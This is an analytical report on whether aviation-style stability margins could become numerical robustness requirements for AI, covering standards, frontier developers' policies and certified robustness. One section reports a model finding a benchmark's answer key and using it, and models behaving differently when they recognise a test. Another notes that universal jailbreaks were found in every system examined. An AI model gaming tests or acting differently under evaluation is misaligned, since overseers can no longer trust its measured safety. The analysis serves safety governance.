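The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, numbered 24029. Part 1 is a technical report that gives an overview (ISO/IEC, 2021). Part 2, published in August 2023, covers formal methods, which prove mathematically whether a network has a given property (ISO/IEC, 2023). Part 3 covers statistical methods, which test a sample of cases. According to ISO/IEC, national members had finished voting on Part 3 by June 2026, but it was still a draft.

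All three parts rely on the idea of a domain, the range of inputs for which the developer designed the system. A domain is roughly equivalent to an aircraft's flight envelope. In a draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC (2022) gave the example of a face detector that needs faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, with more than 70 percent of the face visible. These numbers illustrate how to describe a domain, and other systems do not have to meet them.

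The draft of Part 3 by ISO/IEC (2025) sets out the most detailed procedure. A developer should:

1. describe the domain and the perturbations the system is likely to meet, including their type and intensity
2. set a threshold for acceptable performance before the assessment, and justify it in writing
3. test each perturbation separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations
4. repeat the tests with fresh data once the system is in use.

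The draft lets the company set the limit on how far a system's performance may drop, but the company must consider the task, the context and existing good practice. For example, a speech recogniser might get 95 percent of words right in quiet recordings and 90 percent right with another voice in the background. It would count as robust to background speech if the company had set a limit of 6 percentage points on the drop, but not if the limit were 4 points.

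This resembles the MIL-F-9490D procedure for deriving margins from expected errors, but without the procuring agency's approval or the 50 percent floor.

Setting the threshold in advance at least prevents a developer from choosing it after seeing the result. However, a developer who sets none at the start can set one during development, taking the system's baseline performance into account. By then the developer knows roughly what the system can achieve and could choose a value that should be easy to meet.

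The draft is stricter about combined changes than MIL-F-9490D, which calls for changing one path at a time. A developer following Part 3 would have to test the speech recogniser with, for example, background speech and a poor microphone together.

In another of the draft's methods, the developer counts how often a perturbation makes the system fail and compares the failure rate with the threshold. A small test can make the failure rate look lower than it is. If a system passes all of 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The developer would need about 300 tests without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 percent.

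Two other methods estimate robustness from the network's mathematical properties. The draft recommends using them only to compare networks, not to decide whether a network is robust enough.

### Machine learning in aviation

EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is guidance, but both the developer and an aviation authority would examine the evidence, which makes its review process the closest to the one for flight control margins.

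The guidance treats stability and robustness separately. A trained model is stable if small fluctuations in its input, such as sensor noise, do not cause large changes in its output. Robustness is its ability to keep working in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera-based system. The manufacturer should test both over the whole operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work), including its extremes. Robustness tests should also include inputs from outside that domain and adversarial examples.

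A separate objective covers the training process. Replacing or mislabelling a few training examples, or starting from different random values, can produce a different model. The manufacturer should analyse how much these changes matter.

After engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, they have to check its stability and robustness again, although the suggested tests for the converted model no longer mention adversarial examples. Repeating the checks is sensible because a conversion that rounds numbers differently can change the model's output.

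None of these objectives specifies how much noise to add, how thick the fog should be or how far the output may move. The manufacturer chooses the performance measures as part of its safety assessment. The guidance does specify that the tests should cover all pairs of parameters in the operational design domain. A system with ten parameters, such as visibility and sun angle, at five levels each would have almost 9.8 million complete combinations but only 1,125 pairs of values. A few dozen well-chosen tests could cover every pair, but they might miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine.

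EASA considers formal methods promising for showing robustness, but says they are limited to "local evaluations" in the current state of research. A proof of this kind covers small changes around one input, not the whole domain.

EASA has since moved from guidance toward regulation. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07 (EASA, 2026). These specifications respond to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply them to the rules for particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

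EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and covers systems that operate without a human present.

The aviation industry is writing its own standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983. The two organizations formed a joint committee in 2019. They asked for comments on a draft in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). They were then aiming to publish in June 2026 (slides in SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

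That date has slipped. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would need is due six months later. The consultation described ED-324 as a "process standard", which suggests it will mainly specify the steps developers must take and the evidence they must keep, not a minimum level of robustness.

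### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have no single task on which a rule could protect performance. Their developers have instead written policies about dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A typical policy describes how the company tests for these capabilities and what precautions it will take if it finds them.

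Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 contained something like a margin. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model would still need at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

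Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could continue safely during the tests. If a model passed at 1 unit of effective compute, dangerous capabilities should not appear before 6 units. The next test would come at 4 units, which left room for another 50 percent increase while Anthropic ran the test and responded. This is why the buffer had to be larger than fourfold, but it doesn't show how anyone could know that dangerous capabilities were at least a sixfold increase in compute away when a model passed.

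In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later. It changed the policy to acknowledge the problem.

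Some of the tests also left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it make several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much capability. But if a test underestimates what a model can do, the error uses up part of the buffer, much as an error in the mathematical model of an aircraft uses up part of the gain margin.

Engineers can calculate a gain margin and check it in flight. Anthropic gave a precise figure for effective compute, but it had no equation connecting effective compute to a dangerous capability, so it could not measure how far a model was from that capability.

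The first version of the policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put the required precautions in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy as version 3.0, which relies more on published safety goals and on reports that estimate the risk from the company's models. The company's notes on this version and the next three updates mention no replacement for the sixfold buffer.

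The newer policy does contain a number for capability. One threshold is AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The threshold marks where concern begins but doesn't specify how far below it a model must stay. Shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier policy's threshold for AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult.

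Since April 2026, the trust that helps govern Anthropic has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, has a section on how these reviews work.

Similarly, in its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and to design the tests with an "adequate safety buffer", but it gave no number for the buffer.

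### Attacks on language models and US state laws

Developers also need safeguards that keep working when users try to get around them. In 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of protection for its more dangerous models: access restrictions, automatic filters, monitoring after the fact, and rapid response to newly discovered attacks. The plan did not set a maximum success rate for attacks.

A perturbation set for such attacks is hard to define. ISO/IEC noted that an image of a given size has a finite number of possible versions, whereas the number of valid English sentences is infinite. An attacker can rewrite a request completely while keeping its purpose, and there is no agreed measure of how far the new wording is from the old.

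US state laws mostly require developers to publish and follow their own policies. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it does not set those thresholds.

The numbers in these laws determine which companies must comply and how quickly they must report problems. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An auditor there could check whether a company followed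 its policy, but the law sets no minimum level of robustness for the auditor to check.

### Which documents contain numbers

Among the AI documents in the table, only Anthropic's policies set numbers for the model itself, and those numbers concern its capabilities, not its robustness to changed inputs.

| Document | Perturbation set | Number to be met | Test method | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
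| MIL-F-9490D, for comparison | Changes in the gain or phase of one path | Yes, such as 6 dB and 45° | Analysis, with some tests | Procuring agency |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Kinds of error and attack, without sizes | No | None specified | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Developer defines it | No | Mathematical proof | Developer |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, draft | Developer defines it | No, developer sets a threshold | Statistical tests | Developer |
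| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Noise, bad weather, unfamiliar and adversarial inputs, without sizes | No | Test cases and analysis | Aviation authority |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | None | Sixfold buffer in effective compute | Capability tests | Mainly Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | None | Capability threshold for AI research | Capability tests and risk reports | Anthropic, with some external review |
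| California and New York laws | None | No | Developer's own policy | State authorities |

### Certified accuracy of image classifiers

The closest formal counterpart to a gain or phase margin comes from research on image classifiers. In the draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC asked whether changing one pixel could change a network's label for a picture from "car" to something else, a question with a yes-or-no answer for any given network and picture.

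A 32 by 32 picture has 1,024 pixels with about 16.8 million possible colours each, so changing one pixel can produce about 17 billion different pictures. Changing two can produce more than 10²⁰, which is too many to test one by one in practice, so researchers need a proof that covers them all at once.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed a method that works even for large networks. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each one, runs the classifier on them all, and returns the most common label. A small change to the original picture shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change many of their labels.

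If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets at least a share p of the votes, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, winning 84 percent of the votes gives a radius R of about 0.5, and winning 97.7 percent gives about 1. The program estimates p from a sample, so there is a small chance, usually set at 0.1 percent, that a certificate is wrong.

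Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which R is at least a chosen value. For a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49 percent. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71 percent in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using a second network to remove most of the noise before classification.

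A radius of 0.5 is small. A typical ImageNet picture has 224 by 224 pixels and about 150,000 colour values, each with 256 brightness levels. The certificate covers changing about 16,000 of those values by one level each, or a single value by almost half its range. Fog or a slight rotation would usually change the picture by much more.

A requirement based on certified accuracy would need to specify a radius and the minimum share of pictures that must have correct certified answers. A control loop either has a 6 dB gain margin at a given flight condition or does not, whereas the 2022 classifier had no correct certified answer at that radius for 29 percent of its test pictures. Each certificate also covers only one picture and versions of it within the radius, so a new picture needs its own certificate.

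## Whether the flight-control approach can be copied for AI

The mathematics of gain and phase margins applies only to AI systems that work inside a feedback loop. The flight-control practice of publishing, justifying and waiving margin requirements could be adopted more widely, but for now mainly for systems with one well-defined task.

The case for copying the whole approach needs five premises:

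1. A small set of test changes can stand for many unknown errors.
2. Engineers can measure the margin on the finished system.
3. Experience with past systems can show how large the margin should be.
4. Systems that meet the margin fail less often in use.
5. An authority can enforce the margin and grant reasoned exceptions.

The best-known proposal of this kind would apply aviation's strictness to AI, but not its gain and phase margins. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety-critical AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. It calls for developers to provide quantitative guarantees so that society can mandate a clear level of safety. It notes that about 25 percent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate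 below 0.4 percent per decade. The bridge example supports developing better theory more than it supports setting numerical rules.

### Whether a few test changes can stand for many errors

A worn actuator, a heavy bomb load and a slow computer all affect a control loop's stability by changing the loop transfer function L, so engineers can measure their effects in the same units, decibels of gain and degrees of phase. A margin can therefore protect against a fault that no engineer has thought of, as long as the fault changes L by less than the margin allows.

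AI has no agreed counterpart of loop gain. For the image classifiers described earlier, the radius is measured in colour values. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) uses edit distance, the number of small edits needed to turn one text into another, with a default budget of 5 in its synthetic tests. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one probability distribution has to shift to become another. These measures can't generally be converted into one another. Edit distance also tracks meaning poorly, since adding "not" to a medical instruction reverses it with four keystrokes, while a faithful paraphrase might take fifty.

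*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) criticised the usual focus on tiny changes to images because few concrete security scenarios limit attackers to such changes. An attacker who wants to fool a camera has little reason to keep the change invisible. But the paper also credits the standard measure with making follow-up research easier, which is one benefit of any agreed number.

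Attackers are a bigger problem for AI than for flight control. A gain margin covers the worst change within its limits, so a saboteur who stayed within them could not destabilise the modelled loop, but real attackers look for changes outside them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

One reply is to leave attacks out, as *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) does by treating deliberate manipulation as a security concern, separate from safety. This exclusion is reasonable for a car's response to fog, but misuse is one of the main dangers of a chatbot.

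Another reply is to measure the attacker's effort. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Expert time can be measured for many kinds of attack. However, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. Other people may also be able to copy an attack in seconds after an expert has spent seven hours finding it.

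The closest thing to a defence of the premise is *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), which translates the engineer's safety factor into machine learning. Let θ stand for the ways in which real conditions could differ from the training data. The developer then chooses the model h that minimises

max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ),

where R is the model's expected loss under those conditions and R* is the lowest loss achievable. If a model makes errors on 6 percent of foggy images and the best possible model would make errors on 4 percent, the ratio for fog is 1.5. But somebody has to decide which conditions θ includes. None of these authors defends the stronger claim that a short list also covers errors nobody has thought of.

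### Whether engineers can measure the margin on the finished system

A flight computer can inject a test signal and record how the airframe responds. The airframe responds the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but some AI models behave differently when tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-research test in which Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. The paper also cites Anthropic's analysis of a model's internal activity, which found signs of test recognition on about 26 percent of problems in one coding benchmark but in under 1 percent of real conversations.

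Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour under test conditions minus its rate in ordinary use. Suppose a rule permits scheming in at most 10 percent of cases and a test finds it in 5 percent. If the differential is minus 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25 percent, so the model passes the test but violates the rule.

Running more tests and averaging the results does not solve this. Suppose the average covers equal numbers of tests and real conversations. A model that misbehaves in every real conversation but never in a test has the same average rate of misbehavior as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

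It is uncertain how much models' suspicion of being tested lowers the measured rate of unsafe behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of frontier models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39 percent of those in which it did not. Even if a fifth of the episodes showed suspicion, the measured rate would fall only from 39 to 36 percent. But models may recognise a test without writing it down, and the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways.

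Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit that compares behaviour in test-like and ordinary contexts, then restricts the safety claim to what the comparison supports. For example, if the test conditions make bad behaviour more likely, the test result still gives an upper limit on how likely it is in ordinary use. The audit does not work for tasks that exist only as tests, because there is no ordinary use to compare them with.

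*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) argues more broadly that nobody can yet reliably evaluate a finished advanced AI system, and that such a system could cause serious harm before it is finished. An aircraft with a thin margin endangers nobody until it flies, so a check before flight is early enough, but a check before release might be too late for an AI system that can escape its test environment.

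The premise is much easier to defend for an image classifier than for a language model. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) obtains certificates for language models against changes in format and wording, but only for certain tasks and "to a limited extent". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves limits on how vulnerable a classifier can be to some attacks, and leaves extending this to models that generate text as an open problem.

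### Whether past experience can set the size of the margin

The Air Force took its margins from earlier aircraft that had worked. This was reasonable because a fighter of the 1970s had a lot in common with one of the 1960s.

None of these authors argues that AI has a comparable record. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval regulation for frontier AI, points out that such regulation relies on large samples and well-defined risks. The FAA limits the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch to 0.0001, and according to the study, it is unreasonable to expect similar precision for frontier AI. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, add that frontier models change much faster than traditional safety-critical systems and that users can adapt them after release. They know of no proposed "underlying safety science" for these models.

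A short clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without needing intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Showing that the rate is below that limit with the usual 95 percent confidence would take about three million clean miles, all with the same software. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that human drivers may start driving more aggressively around such cars, which would make the old record a poor guide.

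The best reply is that people can set a useful number before they have the data. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) explains that people use safety factors when they have to decide without enough information. Toxicologists commonly take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals, divide it by 10 because humans may be more sensitive, and by 10 again because some humans are more sensitive than others. A dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram in mice becomes a limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram for people. People can adjust the factors later, as they gain experience.

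Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, found no sign that engineers and toxicologists had ever exchanged ideas about their safety factors. If the two fields developed the method independently, that is some evidence that it is useful in general. But toxicologists start from a measured dose and usually assume that a smaller dose is no more harmful. A rule for AI would need a quantity with the same property. Clausen and Cantwell also stress that safety-factor rules are provisional and specific to their circumstances, which counts against using a single safety factor for all AI.

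Regulators could instead start from an acceptable level of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. To turn such a limit into a robustness margin, somebody would have to work out how the margin affects the probability of harm, which flight control engineers never did for the 6 dB gain margin.

### Whether meeting the number would reduce failures

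The evidence for this premise is weak even in flight control, where the 1977 check did not compare margins with service problems. The premise is physically plausible, because a loop with no margin left will oscillate.

When an AI company must reach a certain score before it may release a product, that score also becomes a target. A score can rise without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure, as the benchmark answer key shows. Control engineers have a milder version of this problem, as with the fragile seventh-order loop described earlier.

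*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluation improved safety in other industries because it tracked real risks and because people kept revising the measures. Car safety efforts first focused on drivers' mistakes, then on how well cars protected their occupants, and later also on pedestrians and cyclists. The paper cites the US road safety agency's estimate that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012. That total combines the effects of many measures, so it supports enforced and regularly revised standards, but not any particular numerical requirement.

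One recommendation for AI is to compare test results with what happens after release. If monitoring showed that AI-written code worked but users often misunderstood it, developers could add a readability test. The same comparison would help with the problem of tests becoming targets, especially if testers kept some cases secret and replaced them often. An AI standard would need revising far more often than the military specification did.

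### Whether an authority could enforce the margin and grant exceptions

The Air Force could refuse to buy an aircraft, and it employed engineers who could check the contractor's analysis. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, doubt that AI has a similar separation of roles. They argue that the public should decide through democratic institutions how much risk is acceptable, and that technical experts should only estimate the risk. In their view, AI companies have taken over both jobs.

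Khlaaf and Myers West favour numerical limits from established schemes such as safety integrity levels, which cap the probability that a safety function fails when needed. The strictest level, SIL 4, allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. To show this by testing alone, a developer would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure.

They are closer to Dalrymple and colleagues on who should decide than the tone of the debate suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers but say that collective deliberation should ideally determine the risk criteria.

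For AI, exceptions are harder to justify than enforcement. When a rocket has low margins, NASA can ask engineers to explain the physics. A reviewer of an AI system would have much less theory to check an explanation against, so granting an exception would depend more on trusting the developer. The exception might also cover only one version of a model that changes every few months. The arguments for binding AI standards concern enforcement, so the case for reasoned exceptions still rests on experience with flight control.

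### Copying the mathematics

Engineers can use the ordinary margin tests on a learned program that controls a machine through feedback. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) describes an autopilot that learned by trial and error. The researchers raised the gain of the actuator command until the loop became unstable, then repeated the test with an added delay, which they converted to degrees of phase. The autopilot had a gain margin above 6 dB and a phase margin above 45 degrees at each of the three reported altitudes. Junnarkar and colleagues' training method, described earlier, builds in a margin from the start.

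Even in a control loop, a stability margin differs from a safety margin. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) analyses filters that correct a controller's commands to keep a machine out of a forbidden region. Strengthening the correction still keeps the machine out of that region, but it can make the loop unstable. For example, a drone might stay clear of a wall while its oscillations grow.

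Researchers who want to extend control theory to other AI systems acknowledge that they cannot simply reuse its definitions. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) explain that control theory works with explicit equations, whereas a neural network learns its behaviour from data. They therefore propose new general definitions of stability and robustness, which researchers would later make specific to each class of AI system. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) also proposes combining control theory with AI, but concedes that control theory has so far relied on hand-built representations and rigid models of human behaviour. Neither proposal yet includes a numerical requirement equivalent to the 6 dB gain margin used in flight control.

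Dalrymple and colleagues' approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that engineers have known the practical limits of such proofs for decades, and that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely soon. A proponent's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls these two critiques the most substantive.

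A gain margin also depends on a model, and it allows for the model's errors by adding a fixed amount. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest that the world model should overestimate possible effects where feasible. But they would then have to decide how much overestimation is enough, which is as hard as deciding how many decibels to require. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) expresses hope that quantitative bounds could eventually give assurance like that for jet engines, but says that current methods cannot give strong assurance about frontier systems.

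### Copying the institution

Four features of the military specification do not depend on loop gain:

- a published table with different values for different operating conditions
- a document that explains the values
- an alternative route, in which the contractor derives a margin from the expected errors, subject to a floor
- a procedure for approving exceptions.

A table of this kind has to apply to a system in a particular use. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) summarises Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument, which compares building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or in how people use it.

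McDermid and colleagues' experience with an electric car motor suggests why the use matters. The motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one specific car. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

The explanatory document would be the easiest feature to copy. Clausen and Cantwell observe that the reasons behind old safety factors sometimes get lost, which makes it hard to decide when to change them. An AI standard could state whether each number came from data, from another industry or from the committee's judgement. The guide to MIL-F-9490D does some of this.

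The alternative route would reward developers who understand their systems well, and the floor would limit the damage if they forgot a source of error. An outside body would still need to approve the analysis, since developers have an interest in a low number.

Khlaaf and Myers West's strongest point applies to all four features. They argue that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" without the methods behind them, which gives only the appearance of safety. A table, a guide and an exceptions board could also give only that appearance if the underlying measurement meant little. This is a good reason to begin with systems whose task and errors people can define.

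### A hypothetical requirement for a camera

Suppose an automated shuttle in a vehicle depot uses a camera to recognise cars. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, supply most of what a requirement for this system would need. They used a checklist of hazards in computer vision to select eight kinds of image change, including frost, blur and noise, and measured each on a scale from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1.

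About 2,000 people then judged whether images showed a car after seeing each one for a fifth of a second. The limit for each change is the point where people's accuracy fell significantly, such as 0.77 for contrast, 0.84 for frost and 0.91 for noise. The depot's requirement could read: "For each listed change, up to its limit, accuracy must not fall by more than the permitted loss." The permitted losses in this table are invented.

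| Operating condition | Permitted loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal speed, change within the limit | 2 percentage points |
| Walking pace, change within the limit | 5 percentage points |
| Change beyond the limit | None set, but the shuttle must detect the poor image and stop |

Hu and colleagues tested ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on images with added noise. The noise reduced its accuracy by 0.45 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 0.61, so the loss was below about 1.45 points with 95 percent confidence. The same result at the depot would satisfy the 2-point rule. ResNet50 failed Hu and colleagues' test, which permits no loss. A classifier with zero true loss would also fail that test about 95 percent of the time, because sampling error makes it hard to rule out a tiny loss. Some allowance is therefore sensible, but its size is a matter of judgement, as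 it was for the 6 dB gain margin.

The wording also needs to prevent averages from hiding a weakness. Suppose accuracy is 95 percent on clear and lightly frosted images but 80 percent on heavily frosted ones. If a fifth of the frosted test images have heavy frost, the average loss is only 3 points, which would pass at walking pace. A gain margin has to hold at every value up to the limit, and the camera should similarly have to pass separately for light, medium and heavy frost. The tests should also combine changes, and eight kinds of change make 28 pairs.

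The depot could not simply reuse the published limits, because they can change with the images. Hu and colleagues found a frost limit of 0.61 instead of 0.84 for a collection of smaller, low-resolution pictures. Repeating the experiment with the depot's own images would be fairly quick, since 5,000 judgements at a fifth of a second each take less than 17 minutes of viewing time for each kind of change.

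Exceptions would be practical here. An operator with an indoor depot could show that frost never occurs there, and one whose camera failed the contrast test could add a radar. A log of missed cars would show over time whether cameras with larger margins failed less often. But testing the eight changes would not reveal that the classifier fails to recognise an overturned car.

### The same wording for a general-purpose model

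If the depot's requirement applied to a general-purpose assistant, almost every term in it would become unclear. The listed changes might include misspellings, paraphrases, other languages and longer conversations. People can agree that a frosted picture still shows a car, but a small change in wording may rightly call for a different answer. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix should get a different response if they add that they want to hurt a neighbour.

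"Accuracy" is also undefined until somebody chooses a task. Weidinger and colleagues observe that developers deliberately make generative AI open-ended, which leaves evaluators with vague targets such as general intelligence. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a specific design against specific requirements and have no test for a "generic" vehicle.

Allowing an average loss of 2 percentage points would also be far too lenient against attackers. An attacker seeking dangerous instructions might need only one successful attempt, and if 2 percent of attempts succeeded, automating 10,000 of them would produce about 200 successes.

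A company could apply the flight-control wording to AI by choosing one task, such as sorting insurance claims into five categories. It could then collect typical claims, agree on the correct category for each, and test how misspellings and unusual phrasing affect the results. The approval would cover only the claims-sorting system. Using the same model to write software or give medical advice would require a different table of requirements.
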